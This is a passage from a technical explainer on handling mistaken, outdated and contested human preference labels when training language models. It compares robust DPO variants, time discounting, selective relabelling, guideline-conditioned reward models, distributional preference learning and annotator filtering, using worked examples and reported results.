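0.9 × (−0.123) + 0.1 × 2.377 = 0.127,

which is exactly the loss on clean data. This works for any ε below one half because the terms for the reversed label cancel out on average.

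An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

L_conservative = (1 − ε)L + εL′.

This is label smoothing applied to DPO. Its average differs from the clean loss, and it discourages the model from becoming more than 1 − ε confident in any label.

The robust loss makes the update from every label larger, including the wrong ones, by adding ε / (1 − 2ε) to the label's weight. It does not identify which labels are wrong. It relies on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the added weight moves the model in the right direction on average.

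It also needs more labels, by a factor of roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² under the paper's assumptions. That is about 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information, so no amount of data would be enough.

Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the method on film reviews. They gave GPT-2 the opening of each review and trained it to continue in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs labelled by a sentiment model. They then flipped each label with a probability of 40%. After 1,000 training steps on the flipped data, rDPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99 out of 1, the same as ordinary DPO on clean data. On the flipped data, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and cDPO 0.83. When the experiment used a separate reward model, the correction raised the final score from 0.78 to 0.94.

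These flips matched the method's assumption exactly, and the team knew their rate. The true rate is unknown for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, so the team tried values from 10% to 40%, and 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO.

The best-performing value of ε may differ from the share of mistaken labels, because the team chose it by how well the model predicted held-out labels, which contain mistakes too. A two-guideline audit would give a better estimate of that share. In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 labels, 18% are wrong by today's standard: 90 are stale, and 90 are mistakes on pairs that the new rule did not reverse. No single value of ε fits this data, because 10% of the labels are wrong on the 900 unreversed pairs and 90% are wrong on the 100 reversed pairs.

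The robust loss also has no lower limit. As the model grows more confident in a recorded label, L approaches zero while L′ keeps growing, so the loss keeps falling. With limited data, a model could therefore keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of individual labels, even wrong ones.

### A different flip rate for each pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, introduce flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), which estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. They assume that an annotator forms a preference as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and that something external, such as a distraction, may then flip the label. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice before any flip, the probability of the recorded label is

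p_recorded = (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p),

and the loss is −log p_recorded.

The flip rate comes from a small logistic model,

ε_x = σ(w · h(x) + w₀),

where h(x) describes the pair and w and w₀ are learned weights. The description covers the lengths of the two responses, how predictable the language model finds their wording, and how far apart their rewards are. Long or convoluted responses, for example, may tire annotators and lead to more errors.

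The table below shows how each method weights a label when the model favours one response by a reward difference of 2. The flip rate is 10% in the first three rows that use one. The last row uses 90%, an assumed FA-DPO estimate for this pair.

| Method | Label agrees with the model | Label disagrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 |
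| FA-DPO, flip rate 10% | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| FA-DPO, flip rate 90% | −0.43 | −0.10 |

FA-DPO halves the weight of the surprising label, whereas rDPO increases it. A high estimated flip rate makes the weight negative, so the model learns the opposite of the label, as if it had been relabelled. At a flip rate of exactly 50%, the weight is zero and the model ignores the label.

A model with the right preferences and few flipped labels fits the data exactly as well as a model with the opposite preferences and mostly flipped labels, because replacing every preference probability p with 1 − p and every flip probability ε_x with 1 − ε_x leaves the probability of the recorded labels unchanged. To choose between them, Xu and colleagues rely on the tendency of neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. They first train the flip model on what the language model has learned early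 on, then update the two models in turn. In one test, accuracy was 97% to 99% with this early stage and 77% to 85% without it.

FA-DPO identifies flipped labels by comparing them with the pattern the language model learns first. If most of the data predates a guideline change, that pattern may be the old guideline.

The team tested FA-DPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and on HH Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses. The table shows how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly.

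| Method | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped | HH Golden, no added flips | HH Golden, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 51.9% | 98.9% | 58.6% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 53.9% | 99.2% | 60.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 47.7% | 96.8% | 56.8% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 70.8% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

The way the team added label flips helps explain FA-DPO's surprisingly good results with 40% flipped. A randomly generated logistic model gave each pair a flip probability, and the team flipped every pair whose probability exceeded 80%. The flips were therefore a fixed function of the pair's features, and FA-DPO was fitting the same type of function. Real annotator errors are much less predictable, as Peters and colleagues found when they tried to predict them from work records.

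The gain of about 5 percentage points on UltraFeedback's original labels is more relevant to real data, because nobody designed those errors to suit the method. But we don't know how many of the labels the method discounted were mistakes. If annotators really prefer short answers in some cases, a flip model based on length could learn to treat that preference as an error.

### Giving older labels less weight

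When a norm has changed, the old labels may contain few mistakes, so a developer needs a way to favour the newer standard. Time discounting gives older labels less weight in training. In the version that Son and colleagues propose, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), the reward depends on the time t:

P(a preferred to b | x, t) = σ(r(x, a, t) − r(x, b, t)).

The aim is to learn the reward at the current time T. NS-DPO therefore multiplies the ordinary DPO loss for a label from time t by

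γ^(T − t − 1),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent labels have a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a label with an exponent of 23 has a weight of 0.95²³ ≈ 0.31, so it counts for less than a third as much as a new one. Weights halve about every 13.5 time steps.

Suppose a dataset has the same number of labels from each of 100 time steps, and the norm changed after step 80. Only 20% of the labels follow the new norm, so ordinary DPO will mostly learn the old one. With γ = 0.95, the new labels have about 65% of the total weight.

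NS-DPO doesn't require the developer to know how preferences changed, but its guarantee assumes a known limit on total change and enough labels from every time step. A lower γ makes the model follow changes more closely and keep less of the old norm, but leaves it fewer labels to learn from.

Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO on simulated preference drift (change over time in what people or institutions prefer). They created the drift by switching reward models or blending the opinions of different countries. In the tests with language models, they trained Llama-2-7B on data spread over 100 time steps and measured how often it ranked pairs correctly according to the final preferences.

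The NS-DPO experiments simulated gradual change by shifting answers to survey questions on global issues step by step from US opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked over 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with around 55% for methods that ignored time. To simulate sudden change, the experiments labelled UltraFeedback pairs with one reward model up to a certain step and another after it. A third set of tests used Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and changed the reward from helpfulness to safety. NS-DPO's advantage over ordinary methods reached 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. With no change, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

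These results show that discounting can work when its assumptions hold, but the simulated changes were much larger than most guideline revisions are likely to be. In the tests of sudden change, the old and new labels differed on 50% to 100% of the UltraFeedback training pairs. When they differed on 70% or fewer, NS-DPO only matched ordinary DPO. A new rule about medical doses, for example, would affect a far smaller share of a general dataset.

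The team also assigned pairs to time steps at random, so old and new pairs had the same topics and response quality. In real data, older pairs often come from weaker models and different users. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the team calculated γ from the date of the change. A developer who knows that date and which rule changed has more precise options than discounting all older pairs.

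### Relabelling only what a new rule covers

Selective relabelling means having reviewers judge again, under the new guideline, only the pairs that a new rule covers. It assumes that the developer can list those pairs, for example by searching by keyword and similarity and then inspecting the results.

In the hypothetical dataset of 1,000 labels, the new rule reversed 100 pairs, leaving 90 stale labels and 10 old mistakes that now look right. If reviewers also make mistakes 10% of the time, relabelling the 100 pairs will leave 90 correct labels and 10 wrong ones.

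Discounting helps these pairs only if the developer also has new labels on the same topic. If every label on a topic is equally old, reducing all their weights leaves the balance between them unchanged. Suppose the old labels have a weight of 0.31 and the developer collects new ones with a weight of 1, of which 90% are correct. The developer needs about 31 new labels to give the two answers equal weight, and about 215 to give the correct answer 80% of the weight. Relabelling achieves a better result with 100 new labels. Discounting also cuts the weight of the other 900 labels by more than two-thirds, although the rule change did not affect them.

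Discounting makes more sense when opinion drifts gradually and nobody knows which pairs are affected. It may also be the only practical option if a change affects most of a very large dataset. When a written rule changes on a known date, selective relabelling should usually work better, though no published experiment appears to compare the two methods on real guideline changes.

A developer also has to get the new labels into a model that has already learned from the old ones. Retraining from the start is safest but expensive, and further training on the relabelled pairs alone may damage the model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Beyond Static Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey ways to update language models without erasing what they already know. Developers can mix the new material with a sample of the old, or limit how much they change the parts of the model that matter most for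 earlier tasks. They add that alignment is a special case, because developers must reweight competing preferences and cannot treat everything the model learned earlier as equally worth reusing. For a rule change, the sample of old data should therefore come only from pairs the rule does not cover.

*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a more targeted procedure for removing the influence of a small set of training pairs. The procedure first trains the reward model in the opposite direction on those pairs, then trains the language model to score well on the affected prompts under the new reward, while penalising departures from its earlier behaviour on all other prompts. The paper uses the procedure to correct unsatisfactory responses, not to update a norm. Unlearning a stale label also does not teach the model what the new norm requires,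 so a developer would still need new labels.

### Training on the date or the written rule

Another approach keeps the old labels and gives the model the information it needs to see why they differ from the new ones. *Engram Injection* (2026) does this for facts that change over time. If an answer changes from blue to green, the model should favour blue when the question refers to a time before the change and green when it refers to a later time. The paper measures

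m(τ) = log p(new answer | question, τ) − log p(old answer | question, τ),

where τ is the time. The model passes if m is negative before the change and positive after it. Under this kind of training, an old label remains a correct example of what was true at the time.

For norms, a date alone may not be enough. Son and colleagues added the time step to each prompt in their experiment with national opinions, but this hardly improved on ordinary DPO. A number such as 101 does not describe what people believe at that time, and the model had seen no labels from that step.

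The text of the guideline contains much more information. If G is the guideline in force when an annotator gave a label, a reward model can take it as an input:

P(a preferred to b | x, G) = σ(r(x, a, G) − r(x, b, G)).

If the model reads the guideline each label was made under, a 2022 label trains it to apply the 2022 guideline, and a 2026 label trains it to apply the current one. The two labels can conflict without either being wrong. When the developer revises a rule, it changes the text the model reads and needs new labels mainly to check the results. The labels collected under the old rule are still useful if the developer later returns to it.

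This works only if the model uses the content of the rule. With just two guidelines in the training data, the model could learn to recognise each as a whole and recall the answers that went with it, which would not help it apply a third. CoPE addresses this problem by training on contradictory policies. OpenAI's rule-based rewards reduce it by having a language model check each response directly against the rules.

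A developer could test a rule-reading model on a revision that was not in its training data. The model should change its choice on the pairs the revision affects and keep it on the others. Checking only overall accuracy would be misleading, because if a revision affects 10% of the pairs, a model that ignores the text can still be right on the other 90%.

Rule-reading training needs to know which guideline version each label was made under, and most datasets don't record this. The guideline must also be clear enough to decide the case. The method cannot help when the guideline told annotators to choose the response they preferred, because the text stays the same while their preferences change.

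### Modelling lasting disagreement

If people still disagree after care and discussion, correcting the minority's labels would misrepresent them. A developer can instead train a model to represent the disagreement. In distributional preference learning (DPL), Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a range of possible scores in place of a single reward. One version describes the range by a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and minimises

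−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

when the annotator chose a over b. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the fraction inside it determines the probability that a random score for a exceeds a random score for b. A second version divides the scale into fixed steps and learns a probability for each.

One pair is not enough to measure the spread. If 70% of annotators prefer the careful answer about painkillers, the difference between the means could be 0.5 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 5 with a combined standard deviation of 10. The model has to learn the spread from many comparisons. For example, if 30% of annotators reject a type of answer even when the alternative is plainly poor, a wide spread explains this better than a low mean.

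To measure how much information is missing from the model's inputs, the team calculates

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each response's range).

A low r² means that much of the variation comes from something missing from the model's input. On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on both. DPL therefore detected that the combined data mixed two standards, without being given the standard behind each label.

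DPL does not identify the source of the spread, because labels from two guidelines could lower r² just as labels from two groups of people could. If the developer knows when each label was collected, it can train separate models on the labels from before and after a guideline revision. A marked rise in r² for both models would suggest that the revision caused part of the spread, as long as the two periods contained similar prompts.

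Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. They scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range, so that a response with some labels strongly against it would score badly even if its average was high. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. With the bottom-1% score, the two versions of DPL did so for 20.3% and 13.4%, and were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The benefit came from this cautious scoring, because with average scores both versions did worse than the ordinary model, at 30.5% and 32.1%.

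This rule favours responses that nobody strongly dislikes. That is reasonable for dangerous requests, but on contested political or personal questions it may reward bland answers. If the spread comes from stale labels, the rule will also penalise responses that the current guideline requires.

Comparisons have a more basic limit that no training method can remove. They show which response people prefer, but not how strongly. In one of the paper's examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each of the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to each of the others. The average benefit is then 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of the labels go against including it. The team proves that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit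 from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, so a developer who wants to account for how strongly people feel has to ask them.

If the developer knows which group each annotator belongs to, a model can learn a separate reward for each group k:

P(a preferred to b | x, k) = σ(r(x, a, k) − r(x, b, k)).

Suppose 70% of annotators choose the careful answer 95% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 10% of the time. Overall, the careful answer is chosen 69.5% of the time, so a single reward model learns a reward difference of 0.8 in favour of it. A group model learns a difference of 2.9 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority, which shows that both groups have firm views.

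Several methods from 2025 can support this kind of training. NUTMEG cleans up careless labels while keeping a separate answer for each group. Zuo and colleagues trained models to predict how 100 crowdworkers would split, which preserves the size of a minority but not who belongs to it. Alaçam and colleagues predicted the ratings of individual people. Modeling individuals avoids assuming that everyone in a group agrees, but it requires far more labels per person. The kidney study, for example, collected 180 to 300 choices from each participant.

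A model that represents several views still has to produce one response. The developer can adapt the response to the user, follow the majority, or look for an answer that most groups accept. The training method allows any of these but gives no reason to prefer one.

### Collecting better answers to unstable questions

When an annotator has no settled view, the best remedy is to clarify the question before training, which may replace an arbitrary choice with a real judgment. "Which response is better?" could become "Which response gives the correct dose?" and "Which would you rather receive?" The annotator can check the answer to the first, while the second is openly a request for an opinion.

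Annotators also need a way to decline to choose, and the form should separate their reasons for declining. If they judge two responses equally good, the developer can train on

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is one half and so pulls the two rewards together. If they cannot judge the responses, the developer should leave the pair out, because it contains no evidence that the responses are equal. "Both are bad" is different again. It may justify equal rewards for the two responses, but the developer should also collect a better one.

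If annotators can decline to label a pair, they may do so to avoid difficult ones. If people with minority views decline more often, the remaining labels will look more unanimous than the annotators are. Developers can check for this by comparing how often different annotators decline the same kinds of pair.

Asking someone about the same pair more than once helps measure how unstable their answers are, but keeping only repeated answers is a crude filter. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives the same answer twice half the time, so half of those labels survive. Someone who chooses response A 75% of the time repeats an answer 62.5% of the time, and 90% of their surviving labels favour A. The filter therefore makes a weak preference look strong. Training on the share of times the person chose each response would preserve the preference's strength, but estimating that share reliably requires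 more than two answers.

Some people work out what they think as they answer. Keswani and colleagues point to earlier work that models this process, so that an AI system can aim for the preferences a person eventually settles on. They also recommend asking people for the concepts behind their choices and for feedback on what the system should aim to do. An annotator who can't reliably choose between two answers about painkillers may still be sure that any answer should mention liver disease, and a developer can train on that requirement.

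## What happens when the wrong correction is applied

In the hypothetical audit of 1,000 old labels, 220 conflict with current judgment: 80 mistakes on settled pairs, 90 stale labels on reversed pairs, and 50 labels on contested pairs, which divide people evenly. A developer who has not run the audit sees only the 220 conflicts and may apply one correction to all of them. The table shows the result as the share of training weight that supports today's answer. The ideal share is 100% for settled and reversed pairs and 50% for contested pairs, since half of people would choose the other response.

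| Correction | 800 settled pairs | 100 pairs reversed by the new rule | 100 contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Flip every conflicting label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove every conflicting label | 100% (720 labels left) | 100% (10 left) | 100% (50 left) |
| Noise-robust loss with ε = 10% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Discount the whole batch by age | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Keep old and new labels as two views | 95% | 55% | 75% |

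### Treating every conflict as a mistake

Flipping labels gives the right target for the first 900 pairs, but only under the audit's assumption that today's answers contain no slips. It does harm on the contested pairs, where it turns an even split into unanimous agreement. If one reviewer or one AI judge supplied all of today's answers, the model will learn that one reviewer's or judge's taste as if everyone shared it. Removing labels creates the same false consensus with fewer labels. It also leaves only 10 labels on the reversed pairs, all old slips that happen to match the new rule.

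Counting every conflict as an error also more than doubles the reported error rate, to 22%, and makes some annotators look less careful than they were. Suppose two annotators each labelled 100 pairs and made mistakes on 10% of them. One worked only on settled pairs and has 10 conflicts. The other had 50 settled pairs and 50 that the new rule later reversed, and has 50 conflicts: 5 mistakes on the settled pairs and 45 labels that were correct under the old rule. A vendor that drops anyone with a conflict rate above 25% would lose the second annotator, who was just as careful as the first.

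### Correcting for random noise when the labels follow a rule

If a share p of the labels favours a response, a noise-robust loss in effect trains the model towards

(p − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With ε = 0.1, the correction raises support for the right answer on settled pairs from 90% to (0.9 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 100%, as intended. But 90% of the labels on the reversed pairs favour the old answer, and the correction raises that to 100% too. The model therefore learns a withdrawn rule with 100% confidence, instead of the 90% that ordinary training would have produced.

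A developer who mistook all 220 conflicts for errors would set ε to 0.22. The target for the settled pairs would then be (0.9 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 121%. No probability can exceed 100%, so training would push the model towards extreme certainty. The correction would also understate minority views. If people are divided 75 to 25 and mislabel 10% of the time, their labels will split 70 to 30. Setting ε to 0.1 recovers the true split, but setting it to 0.22 gives 86 to 14, which is less accurate than the uncorrected labels.

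Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, show how much the pattern of wrong labels matters. They trained a small language model on Anthropic-HH after flipping some labels, either at random or by response length, which created a consistent preference for shorter responses. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that the model ranked correctly after training with ordinary DPO and with Dr.DPO, a noise-robust variant.

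| Labels flipped | Random flips, DPO | Random flips, Dr.DPO | Flips by length, DPO | Flips by length, Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 51.7 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 |

Dr.DPO did better than DPO at every rate of random flips. With length-based flips, it did much better at 10% but was 5 to 7 points worse at 20% and above. DPO's scores rise and fall irregularly, so small gaps may be due to chance, but the reversal appears at all three higher rates. Stale labels resemble length-based flips more than random ones because they also follow a rule. Cho and colleagues' method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking could easily change with small changes to the model. It scored 58.3% with 20% of labels flipped by length, but only matched DPO at 40%.

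Results from other experiments are more mixed. Xu and colleagues, who developed FA-DPO, made label flips depend on the features of each pair and describe the noise-robust losses as moderately resilient overall. Correcting for noise can also reduce performance when there is little of it. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), robust variants did slightly worse than the baselines at the lower noise level and better at the higher one.

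### Discounting everything, or keeping everything

Discounting 1,000 labels of the same age leaves the share of conflicts at 22%. It does help if the developer also has new labels. Suppose the developer collects another 1,000 for the same kinds of pairs, again with 10% slips, and gives the old ones a weight of 0.31. On the reversed pairs, the old rule's share of the weight falls from 50% to 29%. On the settled pairs, the share of wrong labels stays at 10%, but the unequal weights waste information. The usual formula for weighted samples is

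effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

By this measure, the 1,600 labels on settled pairs now carry only as much information as about 1,250 would have. The developer has partly repaired 100 pairs but lost a fifth of the information about 800 others.

A developer who believes that every conflict reflects a legitimate difference of opinion might keep both labels for each pair. Only 50 of the 220 disagreements are on pairs that people really disagree about, so the developer would be keeping 90 labels that apply a withdrawn rule and 80 that are simple slips. The developer would also miss the 50 contested pairs on which the two labels agree. On the reversed pairs, 55% support for the required answer corresponds to a reward difference of only 0.2, so the reward would barely favor following the new rule over breaking it.

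To protect minority views on safety, Oesterling and colleagues propose adding each underrepresented group's distinctive rules to the majority's. These rules can only make a conversation count as more unsafe, so each addition makes the combined policy stricter. That may be desirable when the groups are communities with different experiences of harm. But if a developer applied the method to old data, and one "group" consisted of annotators who had worked under an older, stricter guideline, the combined policy would bring back rules that the developer has dropped.

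### Filtering out people who disagree

Developers often remove annotators instead of individual labels. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common filters remove careless annotators or merely unusual ones. The test required data that still included known spammers, meaning annotators whose work had failed quality checks, and two of the 22 datasets considered were suitable.

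One dataset was DICES, a set of chatbot safety ratings in which 19 of the 123 annotators were spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowdworkers about their working experiences, 40 of whom were spammers. The team ranked annotators by MACE, by CrowdTruth, which scores people on their agreement with others while allowing for ambiguous items, and by each person's average kappa. They then removed the lowest-ranked annotators a few at a time.

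A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the DICES annotators and 81% of the survey's, because most annotators are honest. On DICES, MACE and kappa beat that baseline only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2% to 4%. On the survey, no method beat it. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from the honest annotators' averages. The remaining labels also generally became less varied, most of all with CrowdTruth.

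The filters failed partly because they are designed to detect the wrong behaviour. Most real spammers labelled much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than an honest dissenter does. All three methods worked well when the team added simulated spammers who answered at random. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, only MACE caught them on DICES, and no method caught them on the survey.

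Fleisig and colleagues caution that the quality checks may have misjudged some people. The study did not include a change of guideline, but annotators who followed an older guideline will be far from the average if most of the data follows the new one. When quality checks remove honest dissenters, they do so because of this distance.

Removing inconsistent people can also change the verdict on questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues examined this with data from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. For each person and each theme, such as privacy, they calculated

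inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of their ratings.

A ratio near 1 means someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average, on a 0–100 scale. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts when each verdict came from a sample of five people.

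The paper's appendix suggests a smaller effect. Compared with samples from all annotators, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The headline figure seems to add the two together. The paper also says that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points, but removing half the annotators raises the average by only half the gap between the halves, or about 6.6 points. Flips should also be rarer in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts, aiming to take 64% from the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

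Even an 11% change matters if the developer thinks the filtering only removes noise. The inconsistency measure may partly capture a difference in outlook. Someone who condemns every request on a sensitive topic will have a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes mild requests from serious ones will have a higher one. Keeping only the first person's labels makes the policy stricter, even though the second person may have been the more careful judge. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering improves a reward model.

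### Relabelling with a current model

Developers can also use a recent AI model to flag old labels as wrong. Yeh and Li tested five ways of finding suspect labels on four datasets, and compared removing those labels with flipping them. According to an independent reward model, removing the labels improved on the original data in 13 of the 20 comparisons, while flipping them did so in only 3.

Flipping probably did badly because many of the suspect labels were not simply reversed. Some pairs had no good answer, such as those where both responses were harmful. GPT-4o still had to choose one, so it kept about half of these harmful pairs in the data. A committee of reward models tended to split on them, which made removal more likely. On HelpSteer2, removing the labels GPT-4o disagreed with lowered the score from 6.5 to 5.7, and flipping them lowered it to 5.3. Removing the labels that most of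 the committee disputed raised the score from 6.5 to 6.8.

Replacing every label with a model's judgment can discard useful information as well. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o relabel Anthropic-HH. A chatbot trained on those labels won 49.2% of comparisons with its version before preference training, so the training had achieved almost nothing. With the reference human labels, the figure was 55.7%. The best result, 58.1%, came from starting with GPT-4o's labels and having people check 6% of the data, mainly pairs that a reward model fit poorly. Having people check the same number of randomly chosen pairs gave 52.5%.

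On a second dataset, made up of summaries, GPT-4o's labels did nearly as well as the human ones (59.2% against 60.2%). Newer models may close the gap on Anthropic-HH too, but a developer cannot assume that a judge that works for summaries will also work for questions of harm.

### Where a wrong diagnosis does little harm

If a developer mistakes a stale label for a slip and flips it, the model still trains on the label that is right today, but the developer loses the reason for the change. The developer will then overestimate how often annotators slip, may set ε too high for the rest of the data, and cannot restore the label if the old rule returns. Keeping the original label and its date beside the new one prevents most of this and takes almost no effort.

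Confusing an even, lasting disagreement with answers that people chose effectively at random also makes little difference to an ordinary reward model. In both cases the labels split about equally, so the two responses get similar rewards. The distinction matters when a developer wants to adapt responses to different users, because people who answered at random have no settled view to adapt to.

Attributing every conflict to the old guideline can also be fairly harmless if the developer trains a model that takes the guideline behind each label as input. Of the 900 old labels on pairs with a correct answer, 810 were right under the old guideline. The other 90 are ordinary mistakes, which the model can tolerate or a noise-robust loss can correct.

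### Whether mixed data works well enough

Many developers will object that they do not need to tell stale labels from mistaken ones, because models trained on mixed labels already work well. This is a good argument when the mistakes are random. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on Anthropic-HH beat its starting version 85.4% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels at random lowered this to 80.4%, and flipping 40% lowered it to 69.8%. A developer whose annotators randomly mislabel a tenth of pairs may reasonably accept the loss.

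Large-scale relabelling has also succeeded without asking why the old labels were wrong. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and used people and language models to select and relabel 26 million of them. In the first stage, a language model wrote a new guideline for each pair, and annotators judged the pair by that guideline, regardless of the original instructions. One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for an earlier open model with 70 billion parameters.

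These results are much weaker evidence about labels that are wrong in a consistent direction. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, flipping 20% of labels at random lowered DPO's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, but flipping 20% based on length lowered it by 9. A revised rule usually affects far fewer pairs than a general preference for short answers, so the damage should be smaller, and it will be harder to see in a model's overall accuracy.

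Ghafouri and colleagues answer the same objection by arguing that systematic inconsistencies do not average out as labels accumulate. They also argue that a richer noise model could not handle every case, because a label that contains no preference needs different treatment from one whose meaning depends on the wording. But they accept that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in real training data, or how much they affect the finished models.

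Cost is the strongest argument against diagnosing a small dataset. At the $0.50 per annotation that Ghafouri and colleagues use in their examples, relabelling all 1,000 pairs once costs $500, while the selective two-guideline audit takes 2,300 judgments and costs $1,150. If the developer only wants to train on the current rule, relabelling is cheaper, although the new labels will contain some mistakes and only one person's view of each contested pair. With 100,000 pairs, relabelling would cost $50,000, but auditing a random sample of 1,000 would still cost about $1,150 and could show that most of the stale labels concern a single topic.
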